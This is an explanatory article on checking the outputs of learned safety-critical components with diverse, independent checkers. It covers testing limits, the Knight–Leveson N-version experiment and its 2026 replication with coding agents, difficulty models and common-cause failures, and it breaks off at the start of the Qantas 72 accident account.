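# Checking the outputs of a safety-critical AI component with independent and diverse checkers

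## What it means to check a learned component's output

In safety engineering, a checker is a program, tool, piece of hardware or person that judges whether a system may use another part's output. Engineers put checkers around the computers that control aircraft, trains and nuclear reactors. The task changes when the part being checked is a learned component, which developers train on data instead of writing rules for its behaviour. A common example is a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images. Such a network can be wrong in ways its developers never saw in testing, and a checker is one way to stop the error before it hurts someone.

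The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes what was known about this problem at the end of 2024. It covers systems that act on the physical world, such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, but not purely digital systems such as chatbots. The best image classifier it cites mislabels 3% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. That is about 30 million times the error rate commonly required of a safety-critical system, which is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a mislabelled photograph is a different event from a crash, but the report's committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. Engineers have to design the surrounding system so that it meets the target even though the learned component does not.

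### A camera network and a lidar check

In a self-driving vehicle with a forward camera, for example, a neural network turns each image into a list of obstacles and their positions, and planning software uses the list to choose a speed and a path. A separate lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, scans the same stretch of road. A short conventional program compares the nearest lidar reading in the vehicle's path with the vehicle's stopping distance. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with half a second of delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that distance is 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 metres. If the lidar detects something closer than that and the network's list shows nothing there, the program rejects the list and brakes. Braking is the fallback here, the action taken after a rejection.

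A demand is an occasion on which the system must respond correctly, here an obstacle in the path. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a channel or system fails on a randomly selected demand. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this measure suitable for safety systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, and prefer a failure rate over time for systems that control a dangerous process continuously. A camera network runs continuously, but measuring failures per obstacle rather than per hour puts the network and the lidar check on the same scale.

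A channel is one of several parts that can each produce the answer or bring the system to a safe state. The camera network with its planner is one channel, and the lidar with its braking program is another. Redundancy means having more than one channel or checker, whether or not they differ. Two identical cameras feeding two copies of the same network are redundant. The second pair helps if a lens breaks, but both copies of the network would make the same error on an unusual scene. Diversity means deliberate differences between channels or checkers in method, data, tools, hardware or people. The lidar channel differs from the camera channel in both physics and software.

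Adding sensors does not by itself create a checker. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that its software used a priority scheme to merge the three into one answer. Over the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the label for the victim, who was walking a bicycle, switched among vehicle, other, bicycle and unknown, and the tracking software never established her path. In the example vehicle, by contrast, the lidar program does not contribute to the obstacle list; its only job is to reject the list when the road ahead is too short.

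### Why the specification is missing

A checker needs some idea of what a correct output is. For the braking program, an engineer can write the requirement in one sentence (brake when the measured distance falls below the stopping distance), and a colleague can inspect the code against it. Nobody has written an equivalent requirement for the network. The National Academies committee asks how one would specify that an image contains a car. The rule would have to describe, in pixel values, every model, angle, kind of light and partial obstruction.

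Developers therefore work from examples. People draw labeled boxes around the objects in a large set of images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce the "loss", a measure of its errors on those images. The examples serve as a specification, but always an incomplete one, because no one can collect every possible input. As the National Academies committee points out, zero loss on the training images does not guarantee a correct output for a new image. A network can also fit its examples by relying on irrelevant features. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

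Engineers cannot yet tell what a large network has learned by reading its parameters, so they cannot find such mistakes that way. Some properties of networks can be proved mathematically, but the National Academies committee found that researchers still benchmark these methods on collections of small images, and it judged the methods orders of magnitude behind current perception models. Many of the proofs establish only that small changes to the pixels leave the network's answer unchanged. This property is useful, but a network that has it can still be consistently wrong about what is on the road.

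### How far testing goes

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim, from testing alone, that its network misses no more than one obstacle in a million. Write p for the pfd and assume that one demand does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence, the tester chooses n so large that a system with a pfd of exactly p would pass at most one time in a hundred:

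(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 4.6 / p.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that a reactor protection system must handle 4,603 test demands without failure to show that it meets a target of one failure in a thousand demands. For a target of one in a million, the same formula gives about 4.6 million demands. A test vehicle that met an obstacle every minute, day and night, would need almost nine years to complete them. A single missed obstacle would raise the total to about 6.6 million, and the extra testing would not remove the cause of the miss.

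A pfd of one in a million is not an especially strict target. Ten thousand vehicles that each meet a hundred obstacles a day produce a million demands daily, so at that pfd the fleet would miss one obstacle a day on average. For the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour that civil aviation requires, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that testing would take around 10⁹ hours, or about 115,000 years.

Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a passed test as if it showed that the pfd is one in a thousand. The 99% confidence leaves a 1% chance that the pfd is worse, and the calculation puts no limit on how much worse. It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In the reactor case, all parties accepted the utility's simulator as representative and agreed that they could tell whether the software had responded correctly to each demand. Both conditions are harder to meet in road testing. The tests must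 include obstacles, even rare ones, in the same proportions as the vehicle will meet them in use, and someone must establish what was actually in front of the camera each time.

Repairing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure; after the 130th, it was 70 times. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Repairing a neural network often means training it further, which can change its behaviour on images it used to get right, so it is doubtful how much of the earlier failure-free record still counts as evidence of reliability.

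Aircraft software meets its targets because engineers not only test it but also examine its design closely enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby show that, given 95% confidence that the software is free of faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider such an examination infeasible for most learned components, so they treat these components as untrusted black boxes that need an external check during operation. The National Academies committee agrees that learned components need outside protection but does not go as far, since it also wants developers to redesign them so that they hold a verified accuracy throughout their intended conditions. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*,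 reports committee member Thomas Dietterich's view that a system must detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup.

### Three questions for a checker

A checker's design depends on the question it is meant to answer, and one such question is whether another method gives the same output. For example, a program could compare a perception network's obstacle list with one from a radar tracker or from a second network trained on different images. This comparison needs no written definition of a correct answer, which makes it attractive for perception. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the comparison does not show which is right. The designer therefore has to add a rule for disagreements, such as having the vehicle act on whichever list leads to the more cautious action.

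A checker can instead test whether the answer satisfies a required condition. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A learned controller may fly it in any way within the block, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. Conditions like this are often simple enough for engineers to assure the checking program by ordinary means. Finding facts to test against is difficult. If a program compares the planned path with the network's own obstacle list, it cannot detect a conflict with a pedestrian missing from that list. The lidar program avoids this problem by making its own measurement. It tests only for a clear stopping distance and cannot distinguish a child from a cardboard box. It also covers only one kind of accident, whereas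 a US study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, sorted them into 37 categories.

The remaining check is whether the input is one that the component can handle. Developers build a network for an operational domain, a range of conditions such as motorway driving by day in good weather. A domain detector checks that the vehicle is still within those conditions, and might use satellite positioning to confirm the road and a camera to look for fog. A novelty detector compares each object with the types in the training data and raises an alarm if it matches none. The National Academies committee stresses that both kinds of detector make errors. A novelty detector will miss a new kind of vehicle if it differs from known ones only in a feature that never varied in the training data, because nothing in training led the network to represent that feature. A domain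 detector strict enough to catch nearly every departure from the domain will also stop the vehicle more often without cause. Networks also misread ordinary images, and a check on the input alone would not catch those errors.

### Before deployment, before release and in real time

Engineers can ask these questions at different times. Before deployment, they run the network on recorded drives that were not in its training data and compare its lists with human labels. The National Academies committee wants a team separate from the developers to specify and collect those recordings. This testing can be slow and thorough, but it covers only a sample of driving, and the results apply only to the extent that conditions on the road resemble that sample.

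Checking each output before release suits work that can wait. Suppose the same network also marks roadside barriers on a map overnight. A person or a program can examine every map in the morning and hold back the bad ones before any vehicle loads them. These checks provide evidence about the actual maps the vehicles will use.

A real-time checker works during operation and must finish before the output can cause harm. The lidar program has a fraction of a second to do this. It also needs a fallback, because a moving car still needs an output to act on when the checker rejects the network's. However, its makers only have to catch the errors that occur in operation, rather than show that the network is right in every possible situation.

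### Four possible outcomes

On any demand the network is right or wrong, and the lidar program accepts or rejects its list.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | The vehicle drives on normally | False alarm: the vehicle brakes for no good reason |
| **Network wrong (misses an obstacle)** | Undetected failure: the vehicle may hit the obstacle | Caught failure: the vehicle brakes |

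In the table, "wrong" means dangerously wrong. A network that reports an obstacle on an empty road has also made an error, but that error causes a needless slowdown, which the lidar program is not meant to prevent.

Coverage is the share of the component's dangerous failures that the checker catches in time. If the network misses 1,000 obstacles over the life of a fleet and the lidar program stops the vehicle in time for 900 of them, coverage is 90%. Coverage depends only on the cases where the network fails. These are rare and probably unusual, so a lidar program that performs well in everyday traffic may do much worse on them.

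A false alarm is the rejection of an acceptable output, for example when the lidar picks up spray from a lorry and the vehicle brakes on an open road. A checker that rejected every list would have complete coverage, but the vehicle could never drive, so a coverage figure means little without the false-alarm rate. Avoiding false alarms can also limit the main system's choices. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a planner that has found a safe and efficient manoeuvre but must choose a worse one because the better one would trigger the emergency brake.

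The second channel exists to prevent undetected failures. These occur only when the camera and lidar both fail on the same obstacle at the same time, but separately built channels can fail together more often than they would by chance.

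## Why separately built versions still fail together

The word "independent" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them leads to unsafe calculations. Independent development means that two teams build their programs without exchanging anything about the work. Independent failure is a statistical property: one program's failing on a demand does not change the chance that the other fails on it. If A and B stand for the events that the first and the second program fail on a randomly selected demand, their failures are independent when

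P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

A manager can make development independent by keeping the teams apart. Whether the finished programs also fail independently depends on which demands cause each one to fail, and only evidence about their failures can show this. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain of the "profligate way" in which writers on diversity use the word "independence".

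A checker's coverage, the share of the component's failures it catches, depends on whether its failures are independent of the component's. Suppose a checker has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. If its failures are independent of the component's, it misses one in a thousand of the component's failures. If they are dependent, it may miss one in ten, or all of them, with the same pfd.

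### The argument for multiplying

Engineers first met this problem in conventional software. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which N teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where designers run three copies of a circuit and take the majority result. This works for circuits because they mostly fail by wearing out, and the copies wear out at different times. Three copies of one program would all fail on the same input, so the programs have to differ.

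The expected benefit comes from multiplication. If three programs each have a pfd of p and fail independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p at one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. For a pair of programs, either of which can bring the system to a safe state, it is p², or one in a million. This would also solve much of the testing problem, because engineers could test two programs on 4,603 demands each and claim one in a million for the pair, without running 4.6 million demands.

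Multi-version programming rests on what Avizienis called its "fundamental conjecture", that versions programmed separately are unlikely to contain similar errors. He also suggested that combining versions without the usual verification testing might cut costs and raise reliability. One enthusiast proposed buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s the method was in use. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two different programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when they disagreed.

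### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test whether separately built versions fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, evaluate fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. One condition was whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Before giving the students the specification, Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed.

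Each student wrote a program in Pascal and chose its algorithms. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions by e-mail so that nobody picked up hints in conversation. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program got a different set, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them and hidden the effect the researchers were looking for.

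The 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs, each counting as one demand. A program had to produce 241 true-or-false values per input, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. The researchers checked the outputs against a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had come through several million tests in the earlier experiment. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

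Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was still right on 99%. To find how many inputs should defeat two or more programs by chance, Knight and Leveson started from the observed failure rates, p₁ to p₂₇. Under independence, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

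If the programs fail independently, and P₀ and P₁ are the chances that none and exactly one of them fail on a given input, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates in the paper, that gives about 127 expected joint failures over a million inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the Shape of Code blog, reaches the same figure. The programs actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many.

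| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The total lies 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. In one pair, program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Although program 20 was right on 99.9% of the million inputs, it would have failed as a check on program 8 every time it was needed. The two programmers worked at opposite ends of the country, so being taught in the same class cannot explain the overlap.

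The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which some programs did by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. Because of this, one program failed 231 times and a second failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

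However, programs that share a fault do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it caused more than one program to fail at once on only eight inputs.

### The dispute with Avizienis

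Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment in papers and talks for nearly five years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) quotes their objections and answers them.

Avizienis blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and the use of students. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, well below the rates Avizienis's own group at UCLA had published. The average in one UCLA experiment was 0.27, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its test inputs may have been deliberately difficult. Experience did not protect against shared errors either. An Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program with faults that caused failures correlated with those of a program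 by a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

The critics also countered with a later UCLA experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages and only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that this result counted faults, whereas independence concerns failures. In their own data, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification described algorithms in so much detail that the teams had little room to differ.

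Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed programs make similar errors, while Knight and Leveson counted any coincident failure. The distinction matters when a system has a safe fallback. If a vehicle's two perception programs fail in different ways, a comparison can reveal the disagreement and the vehicle can brake. An interceptor or an aircraft in flight may have no safe fallback, and Knight and Leveson insisted that a system has failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. The objection also didn't change their results. Each of the 241 values was true or false, so two programs that got the same value wrong necessarily agreed, and repeating the vote separately for each value gave identical results.

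The quarrel was partly about which claim the experiment had tested. Avizienis had predicted a "low probability" of similar errors without giving a number, so no experiment could refute him. Knight and Leveson tested the more specific claim of statistical independence because engineers were using it to calculate reliability. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, then collected the same kind of data from twenty programs written at four universities, using methods close to UCLA's. The group also rejected independence.

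The critics had stronger evidence for their claim that a disciplined process produces better programs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later flight-control experiment that followed the UCLA group's revised rules and tested its programs far more thoroughly. At the end, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults, compared with 6 of Knight and Leveson's 27. If most versions are free of faults, it matters much less how the faulty ones fail.

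### Demands that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered a simple explanation for why teams that never meet fail on the same demands: some demands are harder than others. Take all the programs that such teams might write, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on a particular demand x. This is the difficulty of x, which Eckhardt and Lee call its "intensity". Now pick two programs at random. On that one demand their failures are independent, because the teams had no contact, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint pfd is the average of this over all demands:

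joint pfd = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the pfd of an average program, so the first term is the product that the multiplication rule gives. The variance is the excess over that product, and it cannot be negative. It is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, separately built programs will on average fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts.

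The excess can be large. Suppose that 10,000 of a million demands, or 1%, are hard, and that each of two programs fails on 10% of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each program then fails 1,000 times, so its pfd is 0.001. Multiplying the two pfds gives an expected one joint failure in the million demands. But the first program fails only on hard demands, where the second fails 10% of the time, so the two fail together on 100 demands. The joint pfd is 0.0001, a hundred times the product, and the difference of 0.000099 is due to the variance. If the second program is the checker, its coverage is 90%, not the 99.9% one would expect from its pfd.

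Adding a third program and taking a majority vote does not restore the benefit that independence would give. On a hard demand, at least two of the three programs fail with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the system's pfd is 0.00028. That is less than four times better than a single program, whereas independence would have made it more than three hundred times better. Making hard demands rarer does not bring the programs closer to independence either. If only 0.1% of demands were hard, each program's pfd would fall to 0.0001, but the joint pfd of two programs would be a thousand times the product of their individual pfds.

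Eckhardt and Lee worked through a less extreme case, in which the average program fails on two demands in ten thousand and only 10% of programs fail on the hardest demands. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but with Eckhardt and Lee's distribution of difficulty, it takes seventeen. If more than half of all programs fail on a demand, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

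In this model both programs come from the same pool, so the same demands are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that come from different development methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

joint pfd = pfd_A × pfd_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

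A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If each program in the example still fails on 10% of its own hard 1% of demands, but the hard demands differ between the programs, the joint pfd depends on how much the two sets of hard demands overlap.

| Share of all demands that are hard for both | Joint pfd | Compared with the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the same demands) | 0.0001 | 100 times as high |
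| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 10 times as high |
| 0.01% | 0.000001 | Equal |
| None | 0 | Lower |

Multiplying the two programs' pfds gives the right joint pfd only when exactly one in a hundred of the first program's hard demands is also hard for the second. With less overlap, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, even if neither is perfect on its easier demands. Suppose that half of all demands come at night. Program A fails on 0.19% of demands at night and 0.01% by day, while program B fails on 0.01% at night and 0.19% by day. Each has a pfd of 0.001, but their joint pfd is 0.00000019, about a fifth of the product. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini therefore prefer negative dependence to independence as the goal of diversity, so that each version is especially unlikely to fail where the other is weak.

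Researchers have observed both kinds of dependence. Bishop describes a study of reactor-protection programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. Researchers switched on individual faults and measured how often pairs of them caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than the product of their failure rates, and others far less often. In the pairs with strong negative dependence, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never both be wrong on the same demand.

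The same study found that the structure of a task can create positive dependence even when programmers don't think alike. When a program combines several conditions with a logical OR, the result is true if any condition is true. A mistake in one condition therefore stays hidden unless all the others are false. If the others are all false on only 1% of demands, the mistake can become visible only on that 1%, which is the same for every version of the program. As in the worked example, certain demands are "hard", here because of the structure of the task. Bishop notes that the launch-interceptor problem contains many ORs. He estimates that they could raise coincident failures by a factor of ten or a hundred, so Knight and Leveson's problem may be close to a worst case.

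The size of their excess should therefore not be carried over to other systems. The difficulty models cannot supply a replacement figure, because an engineer would have to know how the failure probability of unwritten programs varies across every possible demand. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why multiplying the versions' failure probabilities gives the wrong answer, but *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as essentially conceptual because it requires this knowledge.

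### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Collecting 27 student programs took a great deal of work, but a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects code, can now produce as many quickly. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the original launch-interceptor specification. They made 69 attempts by combining 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Forty-eight attempts produced a program that passed a 200-case acceptance test. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

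The 48 admitted programs ran on one million random inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more would be expected to fail on 115.36 inputs if failures were independent. Two or more actually failed on 429, a difference of 29.20 standard deviations, so the failures were again not independent. The observed number was 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986, which might suggest that the agents' programs were less alike than the students'.

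The programs' failures were probably more alike than the count of 429 inputs suggests, because it includes each input once, whether that input defeats two programs or sixteen. Ron and colleagues also measured the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs. Their figures imply that sixteen programs, spread over all three languages and more than one agent system, failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. Changing the language did not help, since a program in Rust can contain the same geometric error as one in Python. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which every version shared.

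Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 groups in all, and let each group vote. In 11,844 of them, or 68%, the majority was never wrong. That figure overstates the benefit of voting, because 27 of the 48 programs, or 56%, were never wrong on their own. Any group with two flawless programs is itself flawless, whatever the third one does, and 10,296 groups have at least two. Voting masked a majority of faulty programs only in the remaining 1,548 flawless groups, which are 22% of the 7,000 groups with two or three faulty programs.

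The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. Much of that threefold gain comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which the other two members of its group usually outvoted. Without it, the average for single programs is about 173. The worst group failed 419 times, so the clearest benefit of voting was protection against picking the worst program. Careful selection could have done better still by choosing from the eleven admitted programs written by OpenAI's Codex agent, none of which failed. However, the acceptance test could not have identified them, because all 48 programs had passed it.

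The study used one problem and one run per configuration, so other agents or another run would give different counts. It also tested conventional programs that learned models wrote, so it does not show whether two learned models make the same errors when they interpret images.

### How much diversity still gains

Both experiments show that multiplying the pfds of separately built programs is invalid. A second or third program may still make a system safer, as Knight and Leveson were careful to say in 1986. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini later used the Knight–Leveson data to calculate how an average group of three programs would have performed with a majority vote (*N-version design Versus one Good Version*, 2000). The table compares their result with the 2026 figures. The middle column shows the values calculated from the individual failure rates, assuming independent failures.

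| Failures per million inputs | Average single program | Average group of three, if independent | Average group of three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 1986 | 698 | about 1.1 | 37 |
| Ron and colleagues, 2026 | 387 | about 0.3 | 131 |

In the 1986 experiment, voting made the system 19 times as reliable on average, or 11 times with the worst program left out. Multiplying the versions' failure rates would have predicted an improvement of more than 600 times. In the 2026 experiment, the improvement was three times, while multiplication would have predicted more than a thousand. A safety case that relied on these predictions would have understated the danger by a factor of about 30 in the first experiment and 400 in the second.

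It is less clear whether the gain is worth the cost. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality would outperform a single excellent one for the same money, and that the advantage would grow as programs improved. The Knight–Leveson data give his argument some support. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one at a time, the gain from voting first fell to a factor of 7 but later rose as high as 92. The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Voting improved reliability 64-fold in an operating condition where single programs failed about six times in a thousand, but barely twofold in one where they failed about four times in a hundred thousand. Neither experiment was designed to answer Hatton's question, and Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which trend a given project will follow.

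In their 2001 review, the same three authors argued for diversity as a form of insurance: software development produces very uneven results, and a second version protects a project whose first one turns out unusually bad. The reduction of the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419 is consistent with this argument. However, an engineer who wants to claim a particular pfd needs evidence about how often the two channels fail on the same demand, or good reason to believe that what is hard for one is easy for the other, because the value of the insurance is otherwise unknown.

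## What a component and its checker may share

Experiments on coincident failure found that separately built programs can fail together because the same demands are hard for both. A component and its checker can also fail together when something they both depend on goes wrong, such as a sensor, a power supply or a sentence in the requirements. Engineers can look for these shared dependencies before anything fails and often remove them.

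### Common cause and common mode

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), distinguishes common-cause failures from common-mode failures. *Common cause failures* (2015) defines them as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause. *Common mode failures* (2024) defines them as failures of several items in the same way, possibly from different causes. Nuclear engineers combine the two ideas, and Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) covers items that fail in the same manner and from a single event or cause.

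For checkers, it is more useful to define a common-mode failure more narrowly, as one in which the component and its checker go wrong together in the same way, so that the error passes the check.

Suppose a fuse blows and both the camera channel and the lidar channel lose power. This is a common-cause failure and, by the IEC's general definition, also a common-mode failure, since both channels fail in the same way, by falling silent. If the brakes stay off only while both channels keep sending an "all clear" signal, the vehicle stops and no error passes. But if the lidar program sends a signal only when it rejects a list, its silence is indistinguishable from approval, and the planner may carry on with the last list it received.

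Suppose the requirements define an obstacle as anything that stands on the road and is no more than 1.5 metres off the ground. The people who label the training images therefore ignore steel beams that stick out from the back of a lorry at windscreen height, and the lidar programmer discards readings from above 1.5 metres. Both channels report a clear road. This failure has a common cause, the faulty definition, and is also common-mode in the narrower sense.

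A common-mode failure can happen without a common cause. The network might miss a cyclist because of an unusual costume while dirt on the lidar's cover hides the same cyclist from the laser. The vehicle would still drive on, even though the two failures coincided by chance.

The worst outcome for a checker is to agree with a wrong answer. A simple timer can detect that a channel has stopped sending messages, but when both channels miss a beam and report a clear road, comparing them does not reveal the error. The fallback never starts, and the vehicle's log shows the two channels in agreement. Engineers who later use the log to estimate the network's error rate will count the missed beam as a correct answer. The manufacturer may also have accepted a less reliable network because it was counting on the checker.

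### From the requirements to the attacker

A wiring diagram shows only some of what two channels share. The cause of a failure can originate in specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance (Electropedia, *failure cause*, 2024).

The steel beams are an example of a shared requirement, and experiments suggest that faults in shared requirements are hard to remove. Bishop describes the KFK experiment, which produced three versions of a reactor-shutdown program from one specification. Specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing, because testing had mostly removed the design and coding mistakes. In the English, Norwegian and Finnish reactor project, all seven faults found by comparing the finished programs came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five affected only one version, because the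 teams had interpreted the text differently. Comparing versions can therefore expose an ambiguous requirement, but teams have no reason to differ over one that is clear but wrong.

Channels with different sensors may still share a measurement. The planner and the lidar program both use the vehicle's speed to calculate the stopping distance, and both may get it from the same wheel sensor. If the sensor reports 10 metres per second when the vehicle is travelling at 15, both will calculate about 13 metres instead of 26. The lidar program will then brake too late, even if the lidar measures the distance to an obstacle perfectly.

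A checker can also be weak in the same place as the component. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart whose lidar was part of a safety monitor for the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar either failed to detect an obstacle in the blind spot or measured its distance poorly. The team moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, but the cart still stopped much later than it should have, according to the data log. Simulation had not revealed the problem. The team had not yet established the cause and had scaled down distances to fit the room, so the test is a reason to check whether blind spots coincide, but it does not measure how often they do.

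Labels can link the two channels' errors even though the lidar program learns nothing from data. Drawing boxes by hand is expensive, so a developer might mark obstacles automatically wherever the lidar recorded something. A black tyre on the road may reflect too little laser light to get a box, and the network then learns to treat such tyres as part of the road. If the developer makes the test labels the same way, both channels will appear correct when they miss the tyre. The errors of two learned models trained on the same images are linked even more closely.

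An error in the definition of the operating conditions can affect every channel. For example, developers might approve the vehicle for use whenever no rain is falling, which includes times when the road is still wet from a shower. If the vehicle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on that road, its stopping distance rises from 26 to 45 metres. The planner and the lidar program would both still treat 35 metres of clear road as sufficient. A rain detector would not help, because it applies the same definition.

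A shared clock or communication link can make both channels out of date. If a congested network in the vehicle delays camera images and lidar scans by an extra half-second and then stamps them with their arrival time, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during that delay. An obstacle that both channels place at 30 metres is then really 22.5 metres away, which is already too close. Bloomfield and colleagues had a related problem in simulation. Their software could process only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so the delay kept growing, and aligning the time stamps of the lidar and the object detector only partly solved the problem.

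Location matters because one event can damage everything nearby. If the camera and lidar share a roof bracket, a low branch that bends it will tilt both sensors upward, and both may miss a bicycle lying on the road. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case from 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up disabled two more, so only one switch prevented a detonation.

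An update can introduce a common fault into a component and its checker, even if they were separate when the vehicle left the factory. For example, a manufacturer might send both of them a file with the sensor positions of a different vehicle model, causing both to place obstacles in the neighbouring lane. Updating the checker a week after the component gives the manufacturer a chance to notice the error. Shared compilers and processors can also introduce common faults.

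Unlike all these causes, an attacker looks for whatever the channels share. If both accept any software signed with the same digital key, someone who steals the key can alter both and choose when they fail. Past failure rates are of little use in estimating this risk. The attacker may not need access to the vehicle's software, because an image designed to fool one learned model often fools another.

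### The accident near Learmonth

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years.

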